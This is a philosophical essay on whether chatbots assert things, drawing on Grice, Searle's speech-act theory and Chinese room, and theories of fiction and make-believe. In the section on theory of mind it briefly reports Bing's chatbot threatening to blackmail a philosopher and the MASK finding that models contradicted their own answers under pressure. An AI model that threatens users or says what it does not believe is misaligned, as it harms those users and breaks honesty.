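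The Open University's *Searle's objection* suggests that Grice could reply by requiring only that the speaker's intentions fit what the speaker thinks the words mean. The soldier knows that the line isn't about officers, so he doesn't meet this requirement either. The two views disagree about a soldier whose instructors have wrongly taught him that the line means "I am a German officer". He means that he is an officer on the amended Gricean view but not on Searle's. People's intuitions about the case differ. The dispute makes little difference for machines, since both views require intentions and the amended one also requires beliefs about words.

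### Searle's analysis of 1969

In *Speech Acts*, where Searle no longer treated asserting as an attempt to convince, he also dropped the effect that Grice had built into meaning. He thought that the clerk need only intend the traveller to understand, which means knowing what act the clerk is performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his analysis, which applied to the clerk comes to this:

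1. The clerk intends the utterance to let the traveller know that it counts as an undertaking that the last train leaves at 23:40.
2. The clerk intends to give her this knowledge by getting her to recognise that intention.
3. The clerk intends her to recognise it through her knowledge of the rules of English.

An intention of this kind succeeds as soon as the hearer recognises it. If the traveller realises that the clerk is trying to tell her when the train leaves, the clerk has told her. Persuasion is different, because she can recognise that someone is trying to persuade her and still not be persuaded. The third step excludes the soldier, whose plan works only if his captors don't know the rules of German.

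A liar can take all three steps, because none requires the clerk to believe what the sentence says. But the clerk must intend someone else to recognise something, and must know enough English to expect the words to bring about that recognition.

### Meaning and the truth conditions of belief

In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle later set out to define what speakers mean entirely in terms of more basic forms of intentionality that don't depend on language. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way mental states are about things, as a belief may be about trains or a fear about spiders. Intending to do something is only one example.

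Searle holds that many mental states have conditions of satisfaction. A belief is satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an intention if the person carries it out. The University of Western Ontario's course notes on Searle, *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, explain how he applied this to speech. When the clerk says that the last train leaves at 23:40 and means it, the clerk's intention has two conditions of satisfaction. The intention must produce the words, and the words must themselves have a condition of satisfaction, namely that the last train leaves at 23:40. That is also the truth condition of the belief the clerk expresses. Someone who says the same words to test a microphone intends only to produce them.

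A liar gives the words the truth condition of a belief the liar doesn't have. This account of meaning doesn't require a hearer, so it also covers someone who writes down a train time in a diary nobody else will read.

| Account | What the clerk intends | Does the intention concern the traveller's mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Grice, 1957 | That the traveller believe the train leaves at 23:40, partly because she recognises this intention | Yes |
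| Searle, 1969 | That she recognise, through the rules of English, an undertaking that the train leaves at 23:40 | Yes |
| Searle, from 1983 | To produce the words and give them the condition that the train leaves at 23:40 | No |

### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but Schank's program could infer that he didn't by using stored information about restaurants.

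Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English for which Chinese characters to hand back when he receives certain others. The rules identify the characters only by shape. The people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the characters he hands back as answers, but he doesn't know this. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about English stories. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

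Searle held that brains are machines and that something made of other materials might also think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could be enough by itself to produce thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by what it is made of.

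One common objection is that Searle is only a component of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese. His critics could answer that a second system inside him understands it even though he doesn't. Searle thought this absurd, because such a system would know only that one squiggle follows another. He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. This comparison is weak, since a stomach can't answer questions about a story. But the critics need some reason besides good answers to think that the second system understands Chinese, because Searle argues that good answers aren't enough.

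Schank's program relied on knowledge about restaurants that people had written out for it, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on weights adjusted in training. Searle anticipated something like this when he considered a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man could run the simulation by opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Running a language model is arithmetic, which a person could in principle do on paper without knowing what language the tokens came from. So if Searle's argument works against Schank's program, it seems to work against language models too.

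Searle doesn't discuss assertion in the 1980 paper, but his room example can be applied to it. Suppose someone passes in a question in Chinese about the last train, and Searle, following the rules, hands back a sentence that means "It leaves at 23:40". Suppose he also knows the station and believes that the last train leaves at 23:40. His sentence is true and matches his belief, but he hasn't asserted it, because he has no idea what it means. He therefore can't intend anyone to recognise an undertaking about trains in it, which the 1969 analysis requires, or give it the truth condition of his belief, which the 1983 account requires. This gives Searle's followers an argument against machine assertion that would work even if language models had beliefs.

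### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle had to explain why the Chinese sentence is meaningful to people outside the room. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, notes that Searle used three notions of intentionality. Mental states have intrinsic intentionality, so the clerk's belief is about the train whatever anyone else thinks. A printed timetable has derived intentionality, because it is about trains only thanks to the people who write and read it. As-if intentionality is merely a way of talking, as when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, although none of the door's states are about anything.

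The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answered that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. He also held that any intentionality a computer seems to have belongs to its programmers and users.

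Searle's division implies that a chatbot's sentence "The last train leaves at 23:40" has derived intentionality from the practice of English speakers. The sentence can therefore be true or false, as Stone and Stojnić maintain, even if no one meant it on this occasion. But saying that the chatbot thinks or means that the train leaves at 23:40 would only describe as-if intentionality. If an asserter must mean something, it follows that the chatbot asserts nothing. Searle's premises support that conclusion, but he didn't draw it about language models in these works.

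The Chinese room argument also leaves open whether chatbots understand what they output. It is meant to show that running a program doesn't guarantee understanding, which is compatible with some computers understanding for another reason. Searle thought that intentionality requires causal powers equal to those of a brain, and he called it an empirical question which other materials might have them. But he didn't say what those powers are, so it is hard to test whether a given machine lacks them.

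Some philosophers reject the division between original and derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed our brains to represent things that mattered to survival. If he is right, the fact that a language model's states owe their content to the process that shaped them doesn't distinguish them from ours.

### Whether models have intentions

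Another argument against machine assertion starts from intentions and doesn't need the Chinese room. If ants happened to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't be saying anything, partly because they wouldn't intend to produce speech. Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann (2024) and van Woudenberg and colleagues (2024) for the view that chatbots can't form intentions either, and so never assert anything. Gubelmann also stresses that language models have no interests of their own.

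Williams and Bayne reply that models may have states that function partly as intentions do. In 2023, Todd and colleagues reported finding "function vectors", patterns of activity inside a model that represent a task, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By adding or removing a vector, researchers could make the model start or stop doing the task across a wide range of texts. Such a vector resembles an intention in its direction of fit, since its role is to bring about an output rather than describe one.

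This is evidence that something guides what the model does, but Searle's analysis requires a more specific intention. A model carrying out the task "name the capital" might be stating a fact, filling in a worksheet or writing a line for a character in a play. Better evidence would be an internal state that determines, whatever the subject, whether the model is stating a sentence or merely producing it.

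Mitchell Green and Jan Michel proposed in 2022 that, to mean what it says, a speaker might need only an objective, which is less demanding than an intention and may not require consciousness. A training objective, as AI researchers use the term, is a target that developers use to adjust the model, and the model needn't represent it when answering a question. Applying the proposal to a model would therefore require identifying an objective that belongs to the model itself.

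Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever object to the whole approach. Williams and Bayne report that in 2021 the pair called current theories of assertion "parochial" and too anthropocentric, because they present incidental features of human communication as essential. The pair predicted that more abstract theories would include a notion of assertion that fits machines. The objection has some merit, since a definition of flight that required feathers would wrongly exclude aeroplanes. Williams and Bayne answer that Cappelen and Dever neither developed such a theory nor showed that it would be better than the existing ones. A looser definition can always be found, but it may not pick out what makes assertions useful and their speakers answerable.

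Cappelen and Dever's *Going Whole Hog* (2025) addresses part of this criticism by arguing that chatbots answer questions and so must have intentions. Gubelmann and van Woudenberg et al. argue instead that chatbots lack intentions and so don't perform speech acts. Neither argument will persuade someone who accepts the other's premise. Evidence about internal states would help because it doesn't depend on assuming either that chatbots really answer questions or that they can't.

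### Understanding words from text

An asserter presumably has to understand the sentence as well as intend to utter it. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a system trained only on text could understand words like "red", "feathery" or "sad", since it has never seen, touched or felt anything.

Williams and Bayne reply that many concepts, such as addition, infinity and gene, have little to do with the senses. Grasping them is largely a matter of knowing what follows from what, and language models may be good at that. A person blind from birth can partly understand even "red", by knowing that it is a colour, that ripe tomatoes have it and that it is closer to orange than to green. Researchers have also found that the internal states of models trained only on text have structures that correspond to structures in the world. Many leading systems now process images and sound as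 well as text.

These points answer the objection about the senses fairly well, since people often assert things they only partly understand, as when a patient tells a relative the name of a diagnosis. But the points don't answer Searle, whose argument Williams and Bayne explicitly set aside. The man in the Chinese room could follow rules that captured every inference involving the Chinese word for "red" without knowing that the word was about a colour. In Searle's view, adding a camera wouldn't help, because its signals would reach the man as more characters to match by shape. Anyone who accepts this argument will see partial understanding as no understanding at all, though those who reject it can treat understanding as a matter of degree.

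### An argument from causation

Grice's analysis and Searle's 1969 analysis require a speaker to have intentions about what a hearer will believe or recognise. The philosopher Justin Tiehen argues in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* that language models can't have intentions with that content, even if they can have others. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others a theory of mind. The argument runs as follows:

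1. Language models can't learn or understand causal relations.
2. A theory of mind is a theory of what causes mental states and what they cause.
3. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concepts of belief or intention.
4. Performing a speech act requires an intention about someone's mental states.
5. So language models can't perform speech acts.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes observing that something happens from making it happen. Church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836, show that rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. The likely explanation is that long dry spells there tended both to end in rain and to make people pray. If so, then

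P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

where "do" means that someone intervenes to bring the prayer about, whatever the weather has been. The records alone can't show whether prayer causes rain or a drought leads to both, because either hypothesis could produce the same figures. Pearl concludes that no system can learn causes from such data unless it starts with some causal assumptions, and that standard deep learning models start with none. Unlike Searle, he thinks that a program could understand causes if its designers built a causal model into it.

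Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial, and it is unclear how well the claim applies to language models. Besides records of what happened together, their training text includes reports of experiments and a great many direct statements about causes, which is how people learn most of what they know about medicine or engines. Developers also train models by having them write code and checking whether it runs, so training depends partly on the results of the model's own actions. A follower of Pearl could reply that the model still learns only which words and outcomes go together, but that is now a claim about what the model does with the data, and Pearl's mathematics doesn't establish it.

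Results from psychological tests may also count against this conclusion. In 2023, Bubeck and colleagues told GPT-4 that Alice had put a photo in a shared folder and that Bob had moved it without telling her. Asked where Alice would look, GPT-4 named the original folder, which fits Alice's false belief. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-4 did as well on such tests as six-year-olds. Street and colleagues tested questions with six layers of mental states ("I know that you believe that I want" has three), and found that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and adults 82%. Tiehen accepts that these results would refute the argument if they showed a real theory of mind, since six-year-olds obviously assert things.

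The reply is that models could pass the tests in a different way from children. Children have to infer other people's beliefs as hidden causes of behaviour. The words "believes" and "wants" appear in the text a model is trained on, so it can learn which other words go with them. Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the tests made the earlier GPT-3.5 fail, and Williams and Bayne also regard models' abilities in this area as brittle, based on evidence from 2024 and earlier.

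Tiehen adds that a model with a theory of mind should constantly use it to threaten, plead with and deceive people for its own ends. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, but it did nothing further. Tiehen thinks that if models regularly lied to get what they want, this would be much better evidence of a theory of mind than test scores. The MASK results are relevant because models contradicted their own neutral answers under pressure, although the researchers' prompts supplied the motive. But Tiehen's test is as much a test of having goals as of understanding minds, since a person who understood other people perfectly and wanted nothing from them would also fail it.

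The fourth premise has problems too. Children under three may well lack the concepts that Grice's analysis requires, yet they tell people things. Williams and Bayne cite research suggesting that adults also rely on cruder shortcuts in much of their conversation. A clerk who has already told thirty-nine travellers that evening when the last train leaves is unlikely to intend that the fortieth recognise the clerk's intention. One could reply that the clerk is able to form that intention and would do so if the traveller looked puzzled. This would preserve the requirement for adults by reducing it to an ability, but it would still exclude toddlers. Williams and Bayne suggest that proto-assertion needs only some sensitivity to what the audience knows and needs to know, which models may have.

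Tiehen concedes that the argument may not work on theories in which an assertion can express a belief even if the speaker doesn't think about anyone's mental states. It may also fail on Searle's 1983 account of meaning, which requires no intention about a hearer. Searle would still have denied that a program means anything, but his reason would have been that it has no intrinsic intentionality.

### Cooperation and respect

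Even if chatbots lack the intentions and beliefs that the word "assertion" implies, someone could call their statements "quasi-assertions" and point out that a traveller learns the time of a train from them just as well. Freiman and Miller made a similar point in 2020 about airport announcements, which inform passengers in the same way whether a person or a computer makes them. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, accepts that arguments from the definition of assertion may settle only what to call these statements, and looks for a deeper difference in how people pass on knowledge.

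Almotahari's argument uses Grice's later work, which treats conversation as a joint activity whose participants try to make contributions that suit its purpose. Almotahari takes such cooperation to require "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. This kind of respect needn't involve admiration; a boxer respects an opponent's left hook by taking it into account. In a joint activity, if you take my goals into account, I owe it to you to take yours into account. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari argues that we don't owe them this, so they don't have discursive respect, and that they therefore can't assert, because asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge cooperatively.

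This doesn't exclude lying clerks, who can speak cooperatively but choose not to. But Almotahari uses "assertion" more narrowly than Searle does, for a kind of speech whose most successful cases show what it is. A chatbot could fail to assert in this sense and still make statements that count as assertions under Searle's rules.

The weakest step is the inference from what we owe chatbots to what they are like. A chatbot trained to be helpful does seem disposed to take a user's goal into account, as when it mentions that the 23:40 doesn't run on Sundays. Almotahari could say that this isn't deliberation, but then the argument depends on whether models deliberate, and the point about what we owe them adds little. Someone who thought that models do deliberate could reverse the argument and conclude that we owe them some respect. Almotahari also uses the argument to question whether models know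 what their words mean, but doesn't claim to settle the matter.

### Promises by email

If speech acts require a speaker's intention, the spread of generated text causes trouble for human speakers too. In *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, Cousens asks what someone should make of an email that contains a promise, an order or a job offer. Until recently the recipient could assume that a person had written it. Now a language model may have written it, and often the recipient can't tell.

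Cousens presents this as a dilemma. People could recognise a promise only when they know that a human wrote it, which would keep the usual theory but make it very hard to promise anything online. Or they could accept generated promises as real, which would mean giving up the requirement of intention. Theories that emphasise the hearer's uptake don't avoid the problem, because they usually explain uptake as recognising what the speaker intends.

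A defender of the intention requirement can point out that a promise is still a promise even if people can't identify it as one, just as a real banknote keeps its value when there are forgeries in circulation. But if nobody could tell real notes from forgeries, shops would stop taking either, and a promise that no one dares rely on isn't much use. Cousens has therefore found a practical problem with the requirement, but hasn't proved it false.

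Cousens's own solution uses David Lewis's idea of a conversational score, a running record of what the participants in a conversation have established so far. On this view, an utterance is a promise because of how it changes the score, whatever its author intended. A generated email could then contain a promise, and a person could make one without meaning to. Cousens thinks the view is worth accepting despite this consequence. The theory would still need to explain, without appealing to the speaker's intention, why someone who says "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" in their sleep leaves the score unchanged.

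## Sentences with the form of an assertion and no act of asserting

"The last train leaves at 23:40" could be the first sentence of a novel. It would mean the same thing as when a station clerk says it, but the novelist would not be telling anyone about a train, and a reader who went to the station to catch it would have no grounds for complaint. Searle asked how the word "red" in "Little Red Riding Hood" can mean red when the rules that normally connect it with red things don't apply to the storyteller. His answer matters here because critics of machine assertion often say that a chatbot's sentences merely look like assertions.

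### A newspaper report and a novel

Searle compared a newspaper report with the opening of a novel. In the *New York Times* of 15 December 1972, Eileen Shanahan reported that a group of officials had rejected President Nixon's idea of using federal money to let local governments cut property taxes. Iris Murdoch's *The Red and the Green* opens with Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White pottering in a garden near Dublin in April 1916, pleased to have ten more days without horses. Both writers use all their words literally, except perhaps for "pottered".

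Only Shanahan is serious, in Searle's sense of being committed to what she writes. Seriousness doesn't depend on whether the words are literal. "Hegel is a dead horse on the philosophical market" is a serious statement that uses a metaphor, and "Once upon a time there lived a wise King" is literal but not serious.

All of Searle's rules for assertion apply to Shanahan, and none apply to Murdoch. Readers could criticise Shanahan if the officials had in fact welcomed Nixon's idea, if she had no evidence, or if she didn't believe her own report. Nobody expects Murdoch to have evidence about the lieutenant, and she isn't insincere if she thinks he never existed.

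Eagle points out in *Telling Tales* that the same sentences could make up a novel or a biography without any change in meaning. A child who mistakes a story for fact must already understand its sentences to make that mistake, but hasn't learned to treat them as fiction.

Searle denied that novelists perform a distinct illocutionary act of telling a story, because he thought that the meaning of a sentence determines which act a speaker performs with it. If "John can run the mile" were used to perform a different act in novels, it would need a different meaning there, and readers would have to learn a second set of meanings to read fiction. The philosopher Gregory Currie replied that people already use one sentence for different acts without changing its meaning, which is a good reply to Searle's argument as it stands.

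Predelli (2017), in *Determination and Uniformity*, finds the beginnings of a better argument in Searle's paper. It is odd to say "John can run the mile. Yet, can John run the mile?", because people don't normally ask what they have just stated. The two sentences are just as odd together in a novel. This would be surprising if novelists performed a separate act of storytelling instead of stating and asking. The oddness is easier to explain if novelists imitate stating and asking, since the imitations would clash in the same way as the real acts.

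### The conventions of fiction

Searle held that Murdoch pretends to make assertions, but without trying to deceive anyone. She pretends as someone might pretend to be Nixon in a game of charades, not as someone might to get past the Secret Service. People often pretend to do one thing by really doing a simpler one. Children pretend to drive a parked car by really turning the steering wheel, and Murdoch pretends to report events by really writing English sentences.

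Searle pictured the rules of assertion as vertical lines that connect language to the world, and the conventions of fiction as horizontal lines that break the connection. These conventions let a writer use words with their ordinary meanings without taking on the usual commitments. They don't change what any word means, so a person can know English without having learned them.

Lying, unlike storytelling, requires no convention beyond the rules of assertion. Wittgenstein had called lying a language game that people must learn like any other, but Searle disagreed, because anyone who understands a rule already understands what it would be to break it. Storytelling needs a further practice that both teller and audience recognise, and someone unfamiliar with it would take novelists for liars. A liar needs the listener to think that the rules of assertion are in force, whereas a novelist relies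 on readers to know that they are not.

Fiction seldom suspends the rules completely. Searle suggested finding out what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch made no mistake if Andrew Chase-White never existed. But if Sherlock Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has made one. A novel can even contain outright assertions. Searle thought Tolstoy made one when he began *Anna Karenina* with a remark about happy and unhappy families. The rules can therefore apply to one sentence and not to the next, with nothing on the page to mark the change.

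Bergman and Franzén (2022), in *The force of fictional discourse*, object that fiction writers aren't the only people who pretend to assert things. During a sound check before a radio address, President Reagan joked that he had signed legislation to outlaw Russia and that bombing would begin in five minutes. He was pretending to assert something at least as clearly as any novelist, but he wasn't writing fiction. An actress who plays Nora in *A Doll's House* also pretends, but Ibsen created the story. Bergman and Franzén conclude that fiction writers perform declarations, as someone does when resigning, and that these declarations make things true in the story.

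Currie had proposed instead that authors intend their readers to make believe the story, partly because the readers recognise that intention. Bergman and Franzén answer that a father who reads *The Hobbit* to his children has the same intention, although he didn't create the story. These objections to Searle's and Currie's accounts of authorship are reasonable, but they don't affect Searle's claim that neither the author nor the actress asserts the sentences of the story.

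### Why no sign can guarantee force

If the same sentence can appear in a report and in a novel, a sign that shows when someone is asserting it might seem useful. Frege's logical notation had one, "⊢". The British philosopher Michael Dummett thought ordinary language achieves something similar by convention. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green quotes him as saying that assertion consists in deliberately uttering a sentence that people recognise, by its form and context, as used according to a general convention.

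Davidson (1979) argued in *Moods and Performances* that no sign could guarantee that a speaker is making an assertion. If English acquired a special verb form for assertions, jokers, storytellers and actors would start using it at once to make their performances more convincing. The new form would then no more guarantee an assertion than an ordinary declarative sentence does now.

In a later essay, *Communication and Convention*, Davidson imagined an actor whose part requires him to warn the other characters about a fire. He shouts "Fire!" and insists that he means it. Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre. He tries to warn the audience, but his character would shout the same things. Frege's assertion sign wouldn't help him, because the playwright could have put it in the script.

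The argument shows that no sign is enough to make an utterance an assertion. Conventions may still play a part in asserting, and hearers may still usually be able to tell when someone is doing it. The same reasoning applies to fiction, since a historian can begin a true account with "Once upon a time". Searle would have agreed, because he held that no feature of a text makes it fiction.

Labeling a sentence as a statement of fact might help users, but it couldn't turn the sentence into an assertion. Developers could train a chatbot to print "This is a statement of fact" before each factual answer. If a user then asked for a story about a station clerk who talks like a chatbot, the same words could appear in the clerk's dialogue.

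### Why a chatbot may not be pretending either

According to Searle, the author's intention makes a text fiction. He held that "pretend" has the concept of intention built into it, so nobody can pretend to do something without intending to pretend. This is a problem for the view that chatbots only pretend to assert. If a chatbot has no intentions, it neither tells the traveller about the train nor pretends to. If it has the intention that pretending requires, critics can't deny that it asserts on the grounds that it has no intentions. Searle wasn't writing about machines, but this follows from his account of pretending.

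Critics who argue from the absence of intentions therefore need a third description of what chatbots do. Williams and Bayne note that IBM defines a chatbot as a program that simulates conversation. This definition avoids the difficulty, since a program can simulate a storm without intending anything, but it doesn't explain what the simulated sentences are or why anyone should rely on one to catch a train.

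Mimicry doesn't require an intention, since a hoverfly doesn't intend its stripes to look like a wasp's. Training makes a model's output resemble human writing, and that resemblance explains why a chatbot's sentence sounds like a clerk's. The resemblance doesn't explain why a chatbot with a timetable usually gives the right time, when many wrong times would sound just as natural.

"Recitation" fits when a chatbot reproduces a poem, but not when it combines tonight's timetable with the user's route in an answer that nobody may have written before. "Quotation" has the same problem. Chatbots also sometimes appear to quote people, and if we called all their output quotation, we couldn't distinguish those passages from the rest.

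One could also compare chatbot output to a play without an author. Searle thought that the script of a play is mostly a set of instructions, like a recipe for a cake. In *The Silver Box*, for example, John Galsworthy directs the company to raise the curtain on a dining room and has Jack Barthwick stumble in after midnight. The actors do the pretending by following these directions. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, compared its script to the rules one might give an actor for improvising around a theme. A chatbot's developers give it the part of a helpful assistant but don't write its lines, and if the chatbot has no intentions, it can't pretend as an actor does.

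Readers can enjoy a story that nobody wrote. The American philosopher Kendall Walton imagined cracks in a rock that happened to spell out "Once upon a time there were three bears…". Readers might find the story suspenseful or comforting even if they knew how it came about. The comparison works well for a chatbot that produces a story, but less well for one that answers a question about trains. If the answer is wrong, users call it a mistake, which by Searle's test suggests they don't regard it as fiction.

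The simplest third description is that a chatbot produces a declarative sentence that has a meaning but no force, and so has only the form of an assertion. Green similarly distinguishes speech acts from mere "acts of speech", such as rehearsing lines. People rehearse on purpose, so a closer comparison is Green's example of a sleepwalker who says "It's raining outside" without asserting anything.

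### Seven ways of producing one sentence

The table applies these distinctions to "The last train leaves at 23:40".

| Source of the sentence | Meaning | Intention | Force | Who is committed to its truth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An actor playing a clerk | Ordinary | To perform a part | Pretended assertion | Nobody, except the character within the play |
| A pupil reading aloud from a worksheet | Ordinary | To say the written words | None | Nobody |
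| A sleep-talker | Ordinary | None | None | Nobody |
| A recorded announcement | Ordinary | Railway staff intend to inform passengers | Assertion, but not by the loudspeaker | The railway |
| Ants tracing the words in sand | Ordinary, if the marks count as words | None | None | Nobody |
| A chatbot asked for a story | Ordinary | Disputed | Pretended assertion if it has the right intention, otherwise none | Nobody |
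| A chatbot asked for the time | Ordinary | Disputed | Assertion if it has the right intention, otherwise none | Disputed |

The meaning hardly varies, so it can't explain the differences in force. Some philosophers would dispute the meaning column's entries for the ants and the chatbots. According to Mallory, Predelli holds that text produced without intentions doesn't contain words. If so, a traveller who reads the chatbot's answer sees only shapes that resemble an English sentence.

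The actor and the pupil show that having some intention is not enough for asserting. Even intending to make someone believe something may not be enough. Green imagines rehearsing a gangster's lines from the musical *Guys and Dolls*, including one that implies he went to a prayer meeting. Green knows that someone is eavesdropping from a closet and, out of spite, hopes the eavesdropper will think the line is sincere. That intention is enough for assertion on Bernard Williams's 2002 account, yet Green seems only to be acting as if he were asserting. Green argues that openness is missing, because someone who asserts something intends it to be plain what they are doing.

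The recorded announcement shows that words can be an assertion even if nobody intends anything when they are played, provided that someone takes responsibility for them. Whether anyone takes responsibility for a chatbot's answers in the same way is a question about speaking through others. Nobody takes responsibility for what the ants trace or what the sleep-talker says. Chatbots may be like them in having no intentions of their own, but a chatbot's answer can depend on what it is asked and on what the timetable says. The sleep-talker would have said the same thing whatever anyone had asked, and the ants would have traced the same words whatever the timetable said.

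### Derrida's objection and Searle's reply

The table gives intention a decisive role, which the French philosopher Jacques Derrida thought was a mistake. In *Signature Event Context* (1972), he criticised Austin for setting aside speech on the stage and in poems as "parasitic" on ordinary speech. He argued that words work only if people can repeat them in other contexts, a property he called iterability. People can still read a clerk's handwritten notice about the last train after the clerk has died, and anyone can copy it into a play or quote it as a joke. Derrida thought every utterance has this possibility from the start, so no speaker's intention can control what the words do once others can read or hear them.

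Searle replied in *Reiterating the Differences* (1977) that Austin had set fiction and acting aside only because his theory had a limited purpose, and that there was nothing wrong with studying ordinary promises before promises on stage. He agreed that speakers need repeatable words to express their intentions, but he accused Derrida of confusing a sentence type with its tokens, the individual occasions on which someone produces it. Different people can produce tokens of one sentence with different intentions, and Searle wrote in 1994 that nothing significant follows from this about what the original speaker meant. If an actor later repeats the clerk's sentence, the clerk has still told the traveller when the train leaves.

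Derrida replied in 1988 that a theory cannot treat the possibility of such repetition as an accident and leave it for later. He added that the rules separating fiction from ordinary speech are human inventions, and so are partly fictional too.

Searle's argument about the clerk is the stronger one. A notice remains readable without its author, but this doesn't show that the author's intention was irrelevant to what the author did in writing it. A traveller who finds the notice also has good reason to care whether a clerk wrote it to inform passengers or a playwright wrote it as a stage prop.

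Searle's reply to Derrida is less helpful with a chatbot, because it appeals to what the original speaker meant. If the chatbot has no intentions, there may be no original meaning. Its readers would then have only the words and their context to go on, as Derrida thought all readers do. Derrida's view explains how they can still read and use the text, but it doesn't show that the chatbot asserts anything. Doubting that an author's intention can determine what an utterance does is no reason to assume that context can.

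### Make-believe on the user's side

If chatbots neither assert nor pretend to assert, it is puzzling that a traveller can ask one when her train leaves and learn the answer. Mallory's fictionalism proposes that the user does the pretending. It draws on Walton's theory of make-believe, in which a prop is an object that determines what the players of a game are to imagine. If an actor playing Brutus stabbed Caesar with a banana, the audience would imagine a dagger, whatever the farmer who grew the banana intended. Likewise, a chatbot's output can be a prop even though the machine intends nothing. When the chatbot prints "The last train leaves at 23:40", the traveller imagines that a character has told her so.

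People usually use props for the sake of the story, but Walton noticed that make-believe can also teach us about the real world. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites us to imagine Italy as a boot so that we can find a real town. Mallory thinks that people often use chatbots in this way. On this view, the sentence "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything, but hearers can disregard the pretence that Siri speaks and keep the information about the film. The game doesn't make the information reliable, since people can play a similar game with a Ouija board. Siri is a better source because of how it works.

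Mallory thinks the main alternative is to regard users as deluded. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, yet after a few exchanges with its imitation psychotherapist, DOCTOR, she asked him to leave the room. He thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory replies that if she had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She may have been more like someone who cries at a character's death in the theatre and doesn't want a colleague watching. This is plausible, but as Mallory acknowledges, it is a guess, and Weizenbaum, unlike Mallory, knew her.

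The theory of make-believe doesn't depend on Mallory's view that chatbot output is literally meaningless. One could accept, with Stone and Stojnić, that the sentence about the train has its ordinary meaning and still hold that the traveller only imagines someone asserting it. This version is easier to defend because its defender doesn't have to explain how a meaningless string could contain a time.

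Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism makes a chatbot no different in kind from a calculator. Mallory accepts the comparison. A calculator doesn't understand numerals, so on this view someone who types "1 + 1" and reads "2" as an answer is also playing make-believe. Newer chatbots are more convincing props, just as characters in recent video games are more convincing than Pac-Man, but Mallory sees no "metaphysically robust" difference. Williams and Bayne disagree because they think chatbots resemble human speakers more than calculators do, in substance as well as appearance.

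A fictionalist could reply that two things can differ greatly even if neither asserts anything, as a parrot and a doorbell do. This defends the claim that chatbots don't assert, but not the claim that they are merely better props. Mallory says that how far we should trust a chatbot depends on its architecture and training data. If so, a chatbot whose answers depend on internal representations of what is true differs from one that merely sounds convincing, and the theory must account for that difference. Williams and Bayne also question Mallory's comparison between talking to chatbots and using scientific models. They argue that if all scientific models are make-believe in the same sense, the contrast between literal and fictional asserters begins to disappear.

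It is also unclear how many users are making believe. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) considers extending Mallory's account to apologies, and notes that the account doesn't require users to pretend self-consciously. They read the output as a claim about the world and decide whether to believe it. But they treat a clerk's statement the same way, and if the traveller would think and act the same way in both cases, it is hard to see what her make-believe consists in.

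Other users do more than play along. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes people can have when they call a chatbot conscious, ranging from strategic pretence to delusion. Its example of strategic pretence is the company's marketing of the companion chatbot Replika as an "empathetic friend". Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss proposals to treat conversations with such systems as make-believe, and the worry that people who respond to chatbots as real persons may become emotionally dependent. Make-believe may describe some of these users, but Mallory accepts that it doesn't describe those who really believe they are talking to a person.

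### Telling a story and stating a fact

The strongest reason to doubt that chatbot output has only the form of assertion is that chatbots, unlike ants and sleep-talkers, treat stories and facts differently. If a user asks for a story about a night clerk, a chatbot may print "The last train leaves at 23:40" whatever the real departure time is. If she asks when the last train leaves, a chatbot with access to the timetable can look it up. The sentence and its meaning may be the same both times, but the real departure time affects only the answer to her question. She relies on this difference when she decides whether to run for a train.

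A defender of the form-only view can say that the user creates the difference by asking for different things. A calculator might have one key for adding numbers and another for producing random ones. People would rely on the sums and not on the random numbers, but nobody would conclude that the calculator asserts the sums and only pretends to assert the random numbers.

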